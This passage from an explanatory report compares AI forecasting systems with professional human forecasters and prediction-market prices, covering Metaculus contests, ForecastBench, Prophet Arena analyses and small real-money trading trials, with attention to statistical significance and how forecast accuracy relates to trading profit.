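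Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was a fair summary of the results available in July, but Metaculus published a very different result in September.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human forecasts by giving people and bots the same new questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Ten professionals, called Pros and chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compared a team of all ten Pros with a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered. On yes-or-no questions,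 a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and p is the Pro team's. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. Zero means the two teams did equally well. The last column below converts average scores back into a typical ratio between the two teams' probabilities.

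| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

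*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the summer one. The summer interval in the table is estimated from the summer result's p-value of 0.935.

These scores do not follow a steady line like the one fitted to ForecastBench. The bots seemed to get worse over the first four seasons, although the intervals are so wide that their true level may have been about −15 throughout. In mid-2025, those results gave no sign that parity was approaching. By the next comparison with Pros, in early 2026, the gap had nearly disappeared. There was no comparison in between, so the improvement may have been sudden or spread over several months. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

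Better models probably explain part of the jump. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. The programs built around the models seem to have improved as well. Metaculus runs simple bots that search for news and use a single standard prompt. The best of these came first in early 2025 and second the following quarter, but 18th in spring 2026.

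Despite the near-tie in spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, though many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The score is logarithmic, so if one team gives 2% to an event that happens and the other gives it 10%, that one question moves the average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, more than the whole spring gap. Metaculus warns against reading the result as a tie. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions, at −2.5, and ahead on numeric ones, at +3.5, though both samples are small.

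Individual Pros have kept more of a lead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring. In the summer, Pros still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The team results are consistent with AI forecasters equaling the best humans, but the individual rankings are a reason to doubt that they beat them.

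Alexander's evidence included the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that people and bots enter together. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

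## Whether any model beats the market price, 2026

In the summer of 2026, two large analyses compared models directly with market prices. One found no ForecastBench entry that reliably beat the price, while the other found several newer models that did, by small margins, on questions from Kalshi and Polymarket.

### 527 entries against the price

ForecastBench's adjusted scores for market questions already compare each entry with the market price, because they subtract the price's squared error. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym but published the method and code, used these scores to test the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions as of 11 August 2026, including the superforecasters' median. Dominus redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the gap between its score and the price's varied.

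Cassi's gap was +0.0220, with a 95% interval from +0.0055 to +0.0403. The superforecasters' gap was +0.0173, with an interval from +0.0016 to +0.0354. On its own, each result would count as beating the price.

With 527 entries tested, though, some could pass by luck. An entry exactly as accurate as the price has a 2.5% chance of getting an interval wholly above zero. Most entries were so much worse than the price that they could hardly have passed by luck, but 90 were not. If those 90 were all exactly as accurate as the price, about two would be expected to pass by luck, and two did pass.

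Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of those reported. It selects the largest group of k entries whose p-values are all at or below 5% × k/527. The threshold is about 0.0001 for a single entry and 0.0002 for a group of two. Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, so neither counted as significantly better than the price. Among entries that did worse than the price, 442 counted as significantly worse, since the threshold for a group of that size is 0.042.

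The test would have been unlikely to detect a model that was the only one to beat the market. With 2,000 redraws, the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, which is too large for a single model to be listed as significant on its own. This limit did not affect the result for Cassi, whose p-value was well above it.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, which drew attention because of its high score on many of the same questions.

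ForecastBench also compared the 442 with a newer price than the one they were shown, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown. The prompts contain a price from ten days before forecasts are due, while the scoring uses the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore have a score gap of about −0.008.

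On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the figures for market questions in August were:

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, resubmitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time. When given the price, they would have scored better by submitting it unchanged. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that the current figure of 36% was "about right". Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 69 scored better than resubmitting the price would have, although that count is not adjusted for luck.

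### Newer models on Kalshi and Polymarket

A July 2026 analysis, later revised, covers 94,453 forecasts that researchers collected with a version of Prophet Arena's system. One author works at Kalshi. The analysis reports on 18 entries from 14 models, some of which were run with more than one prompt. Each entry made forecasts for at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket.

Five entries had score gaps whose 95% intervals lay wholly above zero. The letters mark different prompts for the same model.

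| Entry | Score gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +0.0014 to +0.0136 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +0.0008 to +0.0073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 | +0.0016 to +0.0063 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +0.0003 to +0.0067 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +0.0002 to +0.0057 |

Eleven of the other 13 were significantly worse than the price. The remaining two, Kimi K3 and one version of GPT-5.5, were slightly worse, but within the margin of error.

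These appear to be differences in ordinary Brier scores, and they are small partly because the models tend to stay near the price. As in 2025, Prophet Arena showed models the price, and the examples of reasoning in the analysis refer to it. Gemini 3, an earlier model, was within five percentage points of the price on 81% of contracts. If a price is off by five points and a model gives the true probability, the expected difference in Brier score is only 0.05², or 0.0025. The positive results therefore suggest that these models improved slightly on a price they had been given.

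The table does not correct for testing 18 entries. If we estimate p-values from the intervals and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, only Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) still clearly beats the market price, while Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) and Claude Fable 5 narrowly miss the threshold. There may have been more than 18 attempts, since GPT-5.5, for example, appears with prompts B, C and D but not A.

### Why the two analyses disagree

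Much of the disagreement could come from the age of the price. Prophet Arena compares a forecast with the price at the time of the forecast. On ForecastBench, a model that relies on the ten-day-old price in its prompt starts about 0.008 behind the market, which is as large as the biggest lead in the table above. A model that improved on the older price by 0.004 would still appear to lose to the market by 0.004. Systems that look up the current price avoid this handicap, and many of the outside entries could do so.

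The tests also use different questions. Of the four platforms that supply ForecastBench's market questions, only Polymarket is a real-money exchange. On half of these questions, the price was within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement. The positive results on Kalshi and Polymarket also come from newer models than most of those on ForecastBench, whose leaderboard has many old entries and adds new ones only after 50 days. None of the tests in this section includes a model released since September 2026.

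A lead of 0.004 is very hard to detect. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many questions are needed to detect a lead of a given size. If the forecast is p, the price is q and the true chance is t, the score gap on one question has a standard deviation of 2|p − q|√(t(1 − t)). This is 0.15 for forecasts 15 points from the price on events with an even chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap then requires about 0.139/gap² questions, which is about 350 for a gap of 0.02 and 5,600 for a gap of 0.005. Detecting a gap of the same size takes fewer questions when forecasts are closer to the price, because the standard deviation is smaller.

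The paper's own live test had about 350 questions for each of five models, in 50 rounds from January to April 2026. The models could see Polymarket's price and search the web, and they forecast in the last ten minutes before each deadline. Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than the price by 0.0049, GPT-5.2 by 0.0041 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.0034. Each of these gaps had a standard error of roughly 0.0036, so none was statistically significant. Grok 4.1 scored worse than the price by 0.0015, and GLM-4.7 by 0.0077.

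The leads resemble those in the Prophet Arena analysis, but they could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. Claude's best category was crypto, at +0.0148, and none of the five models beat the price on geopolitics. The test had only 12 rounds of crypto questions and six of geopolitics, so these differences may not last either.

### Tests without a price, and on interest rates

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without giving them prices, news or search. On questions that resolved after 30 June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. The larger of two older Qwen models roughly matched the base rate, and the smaller did worse. Li and colleagues did not score the market price, so their results show that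 the Claude models could improve on the base rate without outside information, but not whether they could match the market.

Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Li and colleagues chose a date after the earliest Claude training cut-off, but three of the four Claude models had later cut-offs, including January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6.

The Financial Times compared an AI system with both benchmarks on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the test ran from November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. The AI matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong. The AI's explanations show why its forecasts were so close to the market's. For the April 2026 decision, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

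Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. Its *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened. If the market was at 92%, its squared error was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero. Had there been no cut, their error would have been 1 and the market's about 0.85. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so it takes a long time to tell whether the superforecasters' extra confidence reflects skill.

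### How accuracy and profit come apart

Whether a bet makes money depends on which side of the price the true chance lies. Accuracy depends on whether the forecast or the price is closer to it. With forecast p, price q and true chance t, the expected score gap is

(p − q)(2t − p − q).

If a trader buys 2(p − q) contracts, where a negative number means buying No contracts, the expected profit before fees and the bid-ask spread is 2(p − q)(t − q). This equals the score gap plus (p − q)².

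o3-mini forecast a 30% chance for Toronto FC when the price was 11 cents. If the true chance was 15%, the expected score gap is 0.19 × (0.30 − 0.41), or −0.0209, so the price was the better forecast. But the trader buys 0.38 contracts at 11 cents, each worth 15 cents on average, for an expected profit of $0.0152. The bet is profitable because the true chance is higher than the price implies, even though the forecast is far too high. The same bet would make money on average at any true chance above 11%, but the forecast is more accurate than the price only if the true chance is above 20.5%.

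The extra term also means that a forecaster with a positive score gap makes money under this rule if trading costs are small enough. Equal-sized bets carry no such guarantee. In this made-up set of four contracts, the forecaster is very good on one and slightly wrong on three:

| Contracts | Price | Forecast | True chance | Expected score gap, each | Expected profit on $1, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
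| One | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.0400 | +$0.40 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.0021 | −$0.40 |

The average score gap is +0.0084, yet betting $1 on each contract loses 80 cents in total. Buying 2(p − q) of each contract instead puts about 20 cents on the first and less than a cent on the other three combined, and the expected profit is nearly 8 cents. An accurate set of forecasts could therefore lose money under Prophet Arena's original $1 bet.

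### Simulated returns and a $200 trial

The Prophet Arena analysis simulated trades by applying the 2(p − q) rule to its archived forecasts. It used recorded bid and ask prices but assumed that the trades would not move them. Each return below is a percentage of the money staked, and is the sum of the contributions from the score gap and the extra term.

| Entry | From the score gap | From the extra term | Return | 95% interval |
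|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% | +27.4 to +50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% | +16.7 to +42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% | +14.4 to +41.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% | +2.3 to +33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% | −7.8 to +7.3 |

GPT-5.5 (B) made money despite a negative score gap, as in the Toronto example. Returns depended heavily on bet size. With the same stake on every contract, Claude Fable 5 would have earned only about 2%. Many models lost nearly everything under the Kelly criterion, which sizes each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible, because it treats their disagreements with the price as reliable.

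Older models did worse. In another set of results from the same analysis, 10 of the 12 models lost between 4% and 13%, even though the researchers reported each model's result under the best of three betting rules. Only Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had positive returns.

Some simulated profits would be hard to collect. In January 2026, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance that Dallas would get more than two inches of rain that month, while Kalshi's Yes price was 98 cents. The simulation bought No at 5 cents and made 1,900% when the total fell short. Kalshi's prices also implied that more than three inches was more likely than more than two, which is impossible, so they were probably stale or thinly traded. A real trader might have found only a few contracts at 5 cents.

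The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 in real money to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the system updated its forecasts, adjusted its positions and placed orders at the asking price. Of its 396 orders, 236 were filled, across 129 markets. It ended with $360.67, a gain of 80.3% after $26.31 in fees.

Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%, so a handful of trades produced most of the gain. In one example from the researchers' live trading, on 30 March, traders thought an announced release of oil would bring the US strategic reserve below 415 million barrels. Gemini bought 81 Yes contracts at 12 cents because the next official count would predate the deliveries. It sold them the next day at 87 cents, making $60.75. The trade was based on a real insight, but the return could be very different in a month with one fewer such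 trade.

The researchers did not present the trial as evidence of reliable profits. It covered one model in one month, and a $200 account can make trades without moving prices as a larger account would. They had also excluded question types on which models had done badly in earlier data, and they dropped a market on the month's "top AI model" because its rules did not specify whose ranking counted.

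In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a longer trial with more models, six models traded real money for 57 days from 12 January and chose their own trades. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8%, while on Polymarket they lost an average of 1.1%. Models that did more research did not get better results. Poor timing and bet sizes can also lose money, so these losses do not show that the models' probabilities were worse than the prices. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) proposes separating the effects of forecasts and trading decisions by running the same archived forecasts through different trading rules.

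Profit claims from AI start-ups are even harder to assess, and Astral Codex Ten suggests being sceptical of what the companies say about themselves. A spectacular return from one account is weak evidence of skill without the results of the other accounts. If a thousand traders with no skill each made ten even-money bets, on average about one would win all ten.
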